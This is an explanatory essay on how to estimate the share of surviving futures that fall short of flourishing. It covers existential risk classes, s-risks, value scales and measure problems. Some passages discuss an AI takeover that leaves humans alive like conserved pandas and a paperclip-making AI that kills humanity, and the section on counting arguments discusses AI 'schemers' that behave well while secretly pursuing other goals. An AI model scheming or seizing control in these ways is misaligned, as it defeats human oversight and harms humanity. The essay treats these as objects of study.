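# How many possible futures contain survival without flourishing, and how to estimate their share

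## What survival without flourishing means and why its share matters

Survival without flourishing describes futures in which intelligent life from Earth, or some successor to it, survives, but the world it creates never reaches even half the value of the best feasible one. Some of these futures are pleasant, some are worth almost nothing, and some are worse than extinction. Much of the writing on the long-term future leaves them out because it treats the difference between going extinct and lasting for many millions of years as what matters most. The question is what share of the surviving futures they make up.

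*Better Futures*, a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), written partly with Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to live on Earth or beyond it. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would gladly accept this future. But if value grows with the number of good lives, a galaxy of flourishing could be worth billions of times more than a future that stays in one solar system, and on that view common-sense utopia achieves almost none of the value it could have. Other moral views imply that very little is lost.

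*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from MacAskill's research group Forethought, describes a bleaker case in which a superintelligent AI takes control from humanity and creates a future of almost no value. The AI still keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as people now conserve giant pandas.

Max Daniel's *S-risks* (2017) uses an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* to illustrate a future full of suffering. A copy of a human mind, Greta, lives inside a small household computer and refuses to run the house for its owner. The operator speeds up her time so that she spends many months in solitary confinement while only a few seconds pass for him. He wants her to comply and has no particular wish to hurt her. Daniel thought it virtually certain that this exact story would never happen, but he asked his audience to imagine something like it happening to an enormous population of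 such minds.

### Where the idea came from

Most later work starts from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk, in his sense, threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to limit what it could become, both "permanently and drastically". The second condition includes outcomes in which intelligent life survives.

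Bostrom sorted the outcomes into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into the far more capable "posthuman" civilisation that Bostrom thought possible, perhaps because a stable world government has put a stop to progress. A "shriek" is a posthuman civilisation that realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A "whimper" is one that slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he recast the list in plainer terms:

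- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches that maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Only the first of these has to begin with everyone dying. But the classes fit the present question badly in two ways. First, they group dreadful futures with disappointing ones. Bostrom's shrieks include a future in which a single uploaded mind makes itself superintelligent and shapes the world to its own taste, which he says could in the worst case be "worse than worthless". They also include worlds that are merely much less good than they could have been. Second, because of the word "drastically", a future with 40% of the best feasible value may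 not count as an existential catastrophe, even though it loses most of what was possible. Bostrom also conceded that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable.

The general definition of existential catastrophe is disputed too. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves asks whether the term should refer to a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If a civilisation could still build a wonderful future but has become very unlikely to do so, it has kept its potential but lost most of its expected value.

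Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, groups existential catastrophes by what humanity is permanently left with: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but in a terrible form "with little or no value". According to a summary on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord then divides the dystopias by who wants them: nobody, some people who force them on the rest, or most of the people living in them. The last kind is unsettling because its inhabitants would report that things were going well.

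In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik asked how settling space would change the total amount of suffering, without counting happiness. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, and Tomasik thinks such lives are full of suffering. A civilisation with vast computing power might simulate evolution, or its own possible wars, in such detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Its software might also rely on huge numbers of small learning processes that resemble the brain's pain systems. In each case civilisation has survived, and may even be thriving by its own standards.

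In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credited Tomasik with more or less coining the term "suffering risk", or s-risk. They objected that Bostrom's definition of "existential risk" groups futures of vast suffering with extinction, and that people often used the term to mean extinction alone. Tobias Baumann (2017) linked this worry to history, where new technology and too little concern for others have sometimes combined to cause suffering on a huge scale.

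Daniel's talk and the *S-risk FAQ* define an s-risk in similar terms, as a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than all that has occurred on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk now uses a different definition, under which the suffering must be significant relative to the future suffering that one should expect and could influence. If the future will hold a trillion times the suffering of all history anyway, an event that adds a thousand times history's total is an s-risk under the older definition but negligible under the newer one. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks by cause into incidental ones, which are side effects of pursuing some other large goal, agential ones, where powerful beings intend the harm, and natural ones, which arise without any agent.

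S-risks are distinct from futures worse than extinction, because an s-risk can occur in a future that many people would call flourishing. Daniel introduced s-risks as the worst existential risks, both in how many beings they affect and in how badly each fares, but then qualified this because a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness might, on some views, fulfill humanity's potential. Althaus and Gloor give a more lopsided case, in which 10^25 unhappy beings come into existence alongside 10^35 happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, but still far more misery than Earth has ever seen. Conversely, a nearly worthless future may contain no suffering.

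In a 2025 reframing for Forethought, MacAskill splits the job of improving the future into Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. Surviving is stricter than ordinary survival, so the humans whom the AI conserves like pandas would not count. MacAskill asks how good the future gets, whereas Bostrom and Ord had mostly asked whether it falls below some terrible line. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* he uses the example of Cockaigne, the medieval land of plenty where nobody ages and food never runs out. A medieval peasant would probably take a rich country of today for Cockaigne, yet rich countries are still very far from perfect. What people now imagine as utopia could fall short in the same way. MacAskill is mainly interested in making good futures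 better, but he treats s-risks as part of Flourishing and allows that, on some values, they might be the top priority.

### The tools, and a small example

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying tickets in a lottery whose outcomes are the possible futures. The comparison is a good introduction to the little probability theory the subject needs.

The outcome space is the set of all the ways the long-term future could turn out. A probability distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over these outcomes. It can be pictured as 100 tickets, each with one outcome written on it, with likelier outcomes on more tickets. Each outcome also has a value, with extinction at 0, the best feasible future at 1, and anything worse than extinction below 0. The expected value is the average value over all 100 tickets. A conditional probability is calculated by discarding the tickets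 that don't meet a condition and counting the rest. For example, the probability of a good future given survival is the fraction of the non-extinction tickets that are good.

Here are two such lotteries, with invented numbers.

| Outcome | Value | Tickets, hopeful lottery | Tickets, bleak lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Very good survival | 0.9 | 72 | 8 |
| Mediocre survival | 0.1 | 8 | 64 |
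| Terrible survival | −0.5 | 0 | 8 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of extinction. Of the 80 tickets with survival, 8 (10%) lack flourishing in the hopeful lottery and 72 (90%) lack it in the bleak one. The expected value given survival is 0.82 in the hopeful lottery and 0.12 in the bleak one.

Suppose we can fund only one of two projects. A safety project halves the risk of extinction, and the ten tickets it saves have the same mix of outcomes as the other surviving tickets. A steering project leaves that risk unchanged but turns one in eight of the mediocre and terrible tickets into very good ones. In the hopeful lottery, the safety project raises expected value by 0.082 and the steering project by only 0.008. In the bleak lottery, the safety project adds 0.012 and the steering project 0.078. The better project therefore differs between the two lotteries, even though both start with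 the same risk of extinction.

The share of surviving futures without flourishing matters because it affects what to prioritize. If most surviving futures are good, preventing extinction is most of what it takes to get a good future, but if most are mediocre or terrible, changing how the future goes may matter more.

This conclusion is tentative because the example assumes that both projects cost the same and that both are possible. MacAskill regards doubts about whether anyone can improve Flourishing as the strongest objection to his view. The example also somewhat overstates the value of the safety project. MacAskill, crediting Philip Trammell, points out that a world that needed rescuing from extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways. The futures that the project saves would therefore probably be worse than the average future in which humanity survives.

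The share alone doesn't determine the expected value of survival, so we also need to know how the disappointing futures divide among the tolerable, the empty and the terrible. If all 72 disappointing tickets in the bleak lottery were futures worth 0.4, the share without flourishing would still be 90%, but the expected value given survival would rise from 0.12 to 0.45.

The terrible futures can affect whether reducing extinction risk is good, as well as how good it is. Suppose the −0.5 on each of those eight tickets is pure suffering, and someone gives suffering four times the weight of an equal amount of happiness. Each ticket is then worth −2, and the average value of the surviving futures falls to −0.03. By that person's values, the safety project makes the lottery slightly worse. Althaus and Gloor state the general condition that reducing extinction risk is good, by a given set of values,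 only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds the weight those values give to suffering relative to happiness. They recommend cooperating with people who work on survival, rather than obstructing them, and trying to prevent the worst futures.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the split between the two kinds of project an exact form. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let an action move these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁. Then

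change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The essay calls the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. A single action can push them in opposite directions. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also make civilisation permanently somewhat authoritarian, lowering its value by 5% at every later time. If there are no other risks, the existential impact is 0.01 × K₀ and the trajectory impact is −0.05 × K₀, so the world is worse off by 4% of K₀. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so anyone following it would still choose the world government.

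Maxipok would be safe if futures came in two tight clusters, one near zero and one very good, and if no action could put the future anywhere else. The essay calls this condition Dichotomy. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk becomes less useful if the likely scenarios vary continuously in how good they are. He also suggested that futures might cluster because many sufficiently good civilisations might drift towards the best track over time. The essay responds with the example of an immortal dictator with a perfectly stable regime, whose world could have any value from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator happens to want. This is a good objection to the claim that survivors must end up in one of the two clusters, but an estimate is still needed of how often they would end up in between.

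### The steps of an estimate

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island. The chance of landing depends on how big and how close the island is, on how well the crew can navigate, and on whether a few scouting boats could get there even if the main ship does not. An estimate of the share has to deal with the island and with the crew, and it goes roughly in this order:

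1. Decide which futures count as survival and which as flourishing, and fix a scale of value.
2. Choose what to measure. Counting possible futures and weighing them by probability can give very different answers.
3. Model what makes a future valuable, for example as a product of many factors, and see how often the model produces a great one.
4. Run the model again under other moral views, since common-sense utopia is a triumph on some and a near-total loss on others.
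5. Adjust for steering. People may aim at a good future, or trade with those who do.
6. Compare the result with how past and present societies have turned out.
7. Set it beside the probabilities that researchers and forecasters have stated directly.
8. Separate out the surviving futures that are worse than extinction.
9. Use the numbers to rank work on suffering, extinction and flourishing.
10. Ask whether numbers this uncertain can carry a decision at all.

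## Deciding which futures count as survival and which as flourishing

### Who has to survive

When existential catastrophe means extinction, Greaves thinks the best definition is the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Only premature extinction can be a catastrophe, because the heat death of the universe will end humanity whatever anyone does, so survival can't mean lasting forever. She also sees nothing bad in *Homo sapiens* evolving into a different species, because she thinks humans are special for their intelligence and high capacity for well-being, and a successor with both could carry on in their place. Her definition covers descendants who have moved to other planets and leaves out unrelated aliens. Ord's "humanity" likewise includes any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to.

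The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns draws a much narrower boundary in *‘Humanity’*, defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. If a virus removed everyone's ability to reason, or a catastrophe left one man and one woman barely able to feed themselves, humans would still exist but humanity would have ended. It would also end if AIs or uploads (human minds copied onto computers) replaced people, even if the replacements lived better lives and made greater discoveries. She draws on Bernard Williams's thought that it may not matter from a cosmic point of view who makes the art and the science, but it matters to us that humans do. At the other extreme, she cites Derek Shiller, who argued that if artificial minds would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free up resources for them.

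Finneron-Burns's definition is awkward for estimating a share because it already includes flourishing. In a case she calls "Hell on Earth", every human lives a wretched life, and she concludes that humanity has ended. Her definition would therefore exclude some of the worst cases of survival without flourishing from the count. Someone who shares her values can avoid this by counting the machines as survivors and giving their world a value of zero.

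Suppose an AI kills every human and then runs a growing civilisation for a billion years. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi treat this as the extinction of humans but not of human-originating civilisation. Finneron-Burns would call it the end of humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse count it as extinction only if no "morally valuable successor" replaces the humans, so their answer depends on what the machines are like. Machines with rich and happy lives would presumably qualify as successors, unlike machines that feel nothing and make paperclips. Greaves adds that even an AI without feelings might create great numbers of beings who live well, in which case the outcome need not be a catastrophe.

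A test of moral value requires us to judge what the survivors are worth before we can say whether anyone survived. It is cleaner to count the AI civilisation as a survivor either way and to judge the value of its future separately. The paperclip world then counts as survival with a near-worthless future, and the happy machines may have a mostly-great one.

### Where to put zero

Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) similarly measures a future's value by how much better or worse intelligent life from Earth makes the universe. Neither approach requires estimating the value of the whole universe, because anything that would happen with or without us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet, cancels out.

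If nobody else would ever use our part of the universe, the difference is just the value of what our civilisation does there. But MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop intelligence and technology before the Earth became uninhabitable. He also gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our region if nobody from Earth did.

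The later species is the easier case because it is intelligent and comes from Earth. If it builds a civilisation, Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, though after a very long gap. A pandemic that killed every human and nothing else would leave a good chance of this, so Forethought treats the possibility as raising the probability of Surviving. MacAskill cautions that the most likely ways for intelligent life to end would also threaten the planet's habitability.

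Aliens change the baseline instead. Some of the case for expecting them comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin, McCarter and colleagues, 2021). It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand and visibly alter the space they control. In the model, by the time a typical grabby civilisation starts out, others already hold a third to a half of the universe. We see no such regions, so the model implies that grabby aliens, if they exist, expand very fast. The model could also explain why humans appeared so early, because latecomers would find the space taken. But the argument rests heavily on one data point, our own date, which it treats as nearly a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. This depends on assuming that humans might found one within about ten million years. MacAskill cites the model, but his even odds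 are still a judgement.

Forethought has a formula for what aliens do to Flourishing, F. Let f be the expected value of the future and f* the value of the best feasible one, both worked out as if there were no aliens. Let A be the fraction of our resources that aliens would use if Earth's civilisation did not exist. Assume that the two civilisations split the contested resources evenly and use them equally well on average, and that value grows in proportion to resources. Then

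F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2).

The term fA/2 stands for what the aliens would have made of the share that Earth takes from them. If f is 0.1, f* is 1 and A is 0.5, F falls from 10% to about 7.7%. The formula seems to omit the half of the contested resources that Earth's civilisation gives up. Subtracting that loss too lowers F to about 6.9%.

Either way, the share of futures that count as flourishing barely changes. By Forethought's formula, a future would have to be worth 0.5125 on the old scale, rather than 0.5, to be mostly-great. The value of preventing human extinction changes far more. If a later species and aliens each have an independent 50% chance of replacing us, there is a 25% chance that neither will. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing our extinction is worth 75% less than it first seemed, a figure MacAskill also gives as an example.

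Aliens also complicate the paperclip case. In an otherwise empty universe, an AI that fills space with paperclips has a value of about zero. If it takes resources from aliens who would have used them well, it makes a negative difference, about −0.025 with the numbers above. Forethought counts a future as near zero only if it lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so this takeover would count as a case of Surviving. Preventing it would then count as work on Flourishing, which would make such work look more valuable only because the takeover had been relabelled. To avoid this, Forethought moves the zero point for that comparison to a world in which a worthless AI has taken over and spread.

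### Measuring value with gambles

MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to define values between 0 and 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. More generally, it is worth p if it is as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. Negative values work similarly. A future is worth −0.5, for instance, if extinction is as good as a two-thirds chance of that future and a one-third chance of a best feasible one.

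The top of the scale is the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, not perfection. Futures at least that good have a combined probability of about one in ten thousand, as judged by an observer much better informed than anyone today but still unable to predict chaotic events. MacAskill and Moorhouse want the top to stay fixed because, if it rose whenever our prospects did, an action that improved every future would also raise the standard for judging them.

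For gambles to give every future a number, the ranking of prospects (outcomes with probabilities attached) has to meet four conditions, which come from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Someone who thinks a world of monasteries and a world of digital minds are simply too different to rank would reject this.
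- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Some philosophers give this up because of long chains of trades in which every step looks like an improvement and the last world looks worse than the first.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Anyone who thinks that no chance of bliss, however high, could make up for the slightest risk of extreme torment has to reject it.
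- **Independence:** if A is better than B, it stays better when the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both. People who give extra weight to the worst case may disagree.

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that completeness is a very substantial assumption, although the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow this kind of measurement. Some people reject impartial goodness altogether. For them, the question of how many futures fall below half the best feasible value has no answer, even if they can still recognise a terrible future.

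The definition concerns which prospect is better, and someone can think a gamble is better while thinking it very wrong to stake everyone's life on it. People probably confuse these two judgements in their gut reactions. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi mention straw polls in which people were generally unwilling to accept a 50–50 chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They acknowledge that a simple desire not to die could be distorting the answers. If the same reluctance affects judgements about the whole future, people will rate safe and pleasant worlds too close in value to the best ones.

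### Drawing the lines

A future worth at least 0.9 is a near-best future, or "eutopia", and one worth more than 0.5 is mostly-great. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the 0.5 threshold has no special significance, because going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

Greaves also considers thresholds of 90% and 50%, but she applies them to the share of previously expected value that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. If an event lowers the expected value of the future from 0.10 to 0.06, it destroys 40% of that value, so it is not an existential catastrophe by the 50% test, even though both values are far below the line for flourishing.

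The lowest threshold causes the most confusion. Forethought classes a future as not Surviving if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero and something has happened by 2100 to more or less guarantee that outcome. It uses a range because a future run by a misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero, and it wanted a category that matched how people already use "existential catastrophe". Its figure for Flourishing also assumes survival for something like a billion years, so a civilisation that thrived for ten thousand years and then died out would contribute almost nothing.

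Two authors can therefore agree about the world and still report different shares. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 10, nothing intelligent from Earth survives. In 30, an AI kills everyone and makes worthless things forever. In another 10, humans give way to artificial successors whose world is worth 0.95. Humans live on in the remaining 50, of which 30 have a world worth 0.05 and 20 have a world worth 0.7.

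| What counts as survival | Surviving tickets | Share not mostly-great | Share below eutopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any intelligence from Earth, or a successor | 90 | 67% | 89% |
| Humans only | 50 | 60% | 100% |
| Forethought's Surviving | 60 | 50% | 83% |
| Any future worth at least 0.1 | 30 | 0% | 67% |

One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum post, suggested a rule like the one in the last row, under which a lock-in that leaves the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been should count as an existential catastrophe in its own right. If survival means avoiding existential catastrophe, that rule can remove most of the disappointing futures by definition. The average value of all 100 tickets is 0.25 in every row. Authors could avoid this confusion by reporting shares of all 100 tickets before removing the ones they don't count as survival.

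### Is common-sense utopia flourishing?

Common-sense utopia, a future of a hundred billion happy and free people, counts as survival under every account of who must survive, including Finneron-Burns's. Whether it counts as flourishing depends on which gambles would be better than a guarantee of it. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi judge by their common-sense intuitions that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

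That endorsement implies only that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.001, the edge of the near-worthless band. Someone who considers it mostly-great must prefer it to a 50–50 gamble between extinction and a best feasible future. Someone who would turn down a 10% chance of a best feasible future to keep it, but would accept a 50% chance, places it among the mediocre futures.

People who mainly want everyone to live as they choose may well turn down the 50–50 gamble too. But common-sense utopia stays around only one of the about 10²² stars within reach. If value grows with scale, its value is so close to zero that Forethought's definition would class a permanent common-sense utopia as a failure to survive.

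Moorhouse addressed this discomfort in 2026 while answering readers' questions on the EA Forum. He thought a future that achieves only "a tiny fraction of the best feasible future" need not be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction. Common-sense utopia would be radically better than the world today, and the joy and discovery in it would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have achieved and enjoyed so far.

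He is right about that, and the fractions stay the same. "Near-worthless" only means worth little compared with the best futures, and doesn't describe what living in one would be like. On a view that ties value to resources, the near-worthless band includes both common-sense utopia and the paperclip factory, so an estimate of its size should also indicate roughly how many of its futures resemble each.

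## Choosing between counting possible futures and weighing them by probability

Writers on the long-term future often claim that only a tiny fraction of possible futures are good. That fraction depends on a measure, which is a rule for assigning sizes to sets of outcomes. Possible futures don't come divided into units that can be counted, as the tickets in a lottery do, and different measures can give very different fractions. Russia, for example, is about 0.5% of the world by number of countries, about 2% by population and about 11% by land area, and all three figures are correct.

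### Arrangements, descriptions and credences

The most literal way to count possible futures is to divide the region of space that civilisation could reach into tiny cells and list every way of distributing the available matter among them. In nearly all of these arrangements, the matter is a formless gas. Good futures are therefore a tiny fraction of the list, but so are futures with dictatorships, prisons or paperclip factories, which also require very particular arrangements of matter. The count shows that civilisation of any kind is rare, but not what share of the futures in which it survives are good.

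Restricting the list to arrangements that contain a civilisation doesn't help much. Atoms can be arranged in far more ways as loose gas than as cities, so the restricted list would consist mostly of small civilisations surrounded by untouched gas. Civilisations spread over many galaxies would make up a tiny share of the list, however likely people were to found one.

Reasoning alone doesn't even settle what counts as one arrangement. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If the particles have separate identities, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in half of them. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are three arrangements, and they share a state in two thirds. If they also can never share a state, only one arrangement is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that photons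 follow the rule with three arrangements, electrons follow the rule with one, and no known particle follows the rule with four.

Another option is to list descriptions of the future and give each the same probability. This follows what the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when you know of no reason to expect one rather than another. The principle works well for estimating which of three doors hides a prize.

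Finally, one can weigh futures by credence, which is how strongly someone believes each will happen given what they know about how the world works. A future gets a large share if ambition, trade, war and accident tend to lead to it, even if it includes few of the possible arrangements. People need credences to make decisions, but credences are much harder to estimate than counts.

### Why even spreading gives several answers

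Here are five invented surviving futures, of which only A is mostly-great.

| Future | Institutions | Dominant values | Resources used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open to change | Impartial benevolence | All reachable galaxies |
| B | Fixed forever | Self-interest | One solar system |
| C | Fixed forever | Self-interest | One galaxy |
| D | Fixed forever | A strict creed | One planet |
| E | Fixed forever | A strict creed | One galaxy |

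Someone who knows nothing about the future might sort these five futures by institutions and give each kind equal probability. There are two kinds, so A has a probability of 1/2. Sorting by values gives three kinds and a probability of 1/3. Sorting by resources gives four kinds and 1/4, and treating each future as its own kind gives 1/5. The share of survival without flourishing is therefore 50%, 67%, 75% or 80%, depending only on how the futures are sorted. Dividing the probability differently within a kind doesn't change these shares, because A is always the only future of its kind.

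Other ways of dividing up the outcomes give still other numbers. If the list of values names ten strict creeds separately, A falls to 1/12. If the list only separates mostly-great futures from all others, A goes back up to 1/2. Every such list also omits the outcomes nobody has thought of.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic puzzle of this type in 1889. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line from one point on the circle to another. He asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle. If the chord's two ends are random points on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If the chord crosses a radius at right angles at a random point along it, the answer is 1/2. If the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, quotes Bertrand's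 conclusion that none of these answers is true or false because the question is badly posed.

The same thing happens with quantities that vary smoothly, including many that matter for the future. Suppose civilisation will settle a sphere of space whose radius is somewhere between zero and the farthest it could reach, and suppose value is proportional to the volume settled. A mostly-great future has to fill more than half of the greatest possible volume, which takes a radius above 79% of the maximum. Spreading probability evenly over the radius gives a 21% chance of a mostly-great future, while spreading it evenly over the volume gives 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the puzzle with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether one spreads probability evenly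 over side length, face area or volume.

Using only the most detailed descriptions is a natural repair, but it does not always work. With two tossed coins, the list "no heads, one head, two heads" is too coarse, and splitting "one head" into its two cases gives the right probabilities. Norton notes that this split is right only because we already know the coins are fair and were tossed independently. If a collector had laid them out in a display case, one head and one tail might be nearly certain. Continuous quantities also have no most detailed description, since any interval can be divided again. And if civilisation might last one year, two years, three years and so on without limit, no equal probabilities for these cases can add up to 1.

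In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Nicholas Shackel argues that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox: "Distinction", which treats Bertrand's question as several different problems, and "Well-posing", which looks for a single right answer. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to find one by requiring the same probabilities for every equivalent statement of a problem. That can work for a circle, which looks the same after you turn it. But no similar symmetry connects institutions to values or resources, so for the long-term future it seems better to treat these as different questions.

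Norton would rather give up the probabilities. He agrees that someone with no reason to prefer one alternative to another shouldn't prefer it, but denies that the alternatives must therefore have equal probabilities. In complete ignorance, he thinks, "one head" may have the same support as "first coin heads, second coin tails", even though it also covers "first coin tails, second coin heads". Probabilities can't behave like this if both cases are possible and equally likely. Someone this ignorant about the long-term future couldn't estimate the share of futures that contain survival without flourishing. But most people know something about how wars start, how governments fall and what people do when they get rich, and they can use that knowledge to set their credences.

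### The argument from *Value is Fragile*

The best-known argument that good futures are rare comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. He claims that a future not shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind that never got bored could spend eternity replaying a single perfect experience. A mind that didn't care whether its feelings matched anything real could feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would be this bad, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

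The counting version of this argument is that the space of possible goals is enormous and worthwhile goals need many particular features at once. Nearly all goals, and nearly all the arrangements of matter they would lead to, are therefore worthless. In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky compared the reasoning to explaining why a random lottery ticket won't win: "big space, small target, poor aim".

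The missing-value cases are good evidence that only a small share of possible futures would be good, at least for anyone who reacts to them as Yudkowsky does, but they don't show that we are likely to miss those futures. For that, he relies on a separate claim, that if people stop steering the future, nothing else in the universe will steer it towards what they value. His conclusion therefore applies only to futures that human values no longer shape, and it doesn't give the probability that we will end up in one.

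Readers challenged both parts at the time. One objected that a claim about the "vast majority" of possible minds needs a measure, and that a design that drives its rivals extinct should get far more weight than they do. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. If he is right, the existence of things we value is only weak evidence that an unguided process would produce them again.

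### Why a small target can still be likely

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) calls it a mistake to conclude that mostly-great futures are very unlikely just because they are a narrow target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Likewise, only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but natural selection produced flight in animals more than once without anyone aiming for it.

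Some arithmetic shows how far volume and probability can come apart. Suppose there are a million equally detailed futures, of which ten are mostly-great. By count their share is 0.001%. But if each of the ten is 50,000 times as likely as each of the others, the probability that one of them happens is about one third. In general, if n out of N futures are good, and each good one is w times as likely as each of the rest, the probability of a good future is

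nw / (nw + N − n).

Counting gives n and N. To find w, one has to know what produces the futures.

The most forceful criticism of counting comes from a dispute about AI. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) examines the argument that training will probably produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well while secretly pursuing other goals, because more goals would lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning would rule out things that happen all the time. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. Of all the rules that fit those examples, the fraction that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for Belrose and Pope's mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do learn to add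 numbers they haven't seen.

Networks can learn the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks were usually quite close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training somehow avoids these nearby bad solutions, and we would not have predicted that by giving every rule equal weight.

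In the discussion below the essay, defenders of the argument reply that nobody should count every rule equally. Simple rules correspond to more settings of a network's internal numbers than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules like addition, and gives the correct prediction that the network will learn. The defenders think that unwanted goals still vastly outnumber wanted ones under this weighting. A sceptic in the same discussion asks what the counting adds once the weights differ so much.

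The reply deals with the addition example, but only by using facts about how training works, which is what the critics wanted. But Belrose and Pope go too far in the opposite direction when they conclude that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is low. They need separate evidence for that, and they only sketch it briefly, mainly by discussing which functions networks learn most easily.

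*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) is more moderate and compares choosing a measure to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and some measures can similarly make a small set of outcomes look large. A commenter responds that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals unless someone builds the desired answer into it. The author replies that this is itself a counting argument, since "almost any" also needs a measure. The author's counterexample is that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily.

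The two of them largely agree. Both accept that a count is some evidence, and that most of the work is finding out how the real process selects. That work is much harder for the long-term future than for neural networks, because researchers can train a thousand networks and see what they learn, but they can't run a thousand civilisations for a billion years. Any value of w therefore has to rest largely on judgement.

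### A baseline without extra effort

In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a compromise between counting futures and weighting them by their full probability. They ask what fraction of the futures in which we survive would be mostly-great, weighting each future by how likely it would be if nobody made serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best overall outcome. A more precise version later in the essay allows only as much of this effort as there is today. Mostly-great futures count as a narrow target if their probability under these conditions is less than about 1%.

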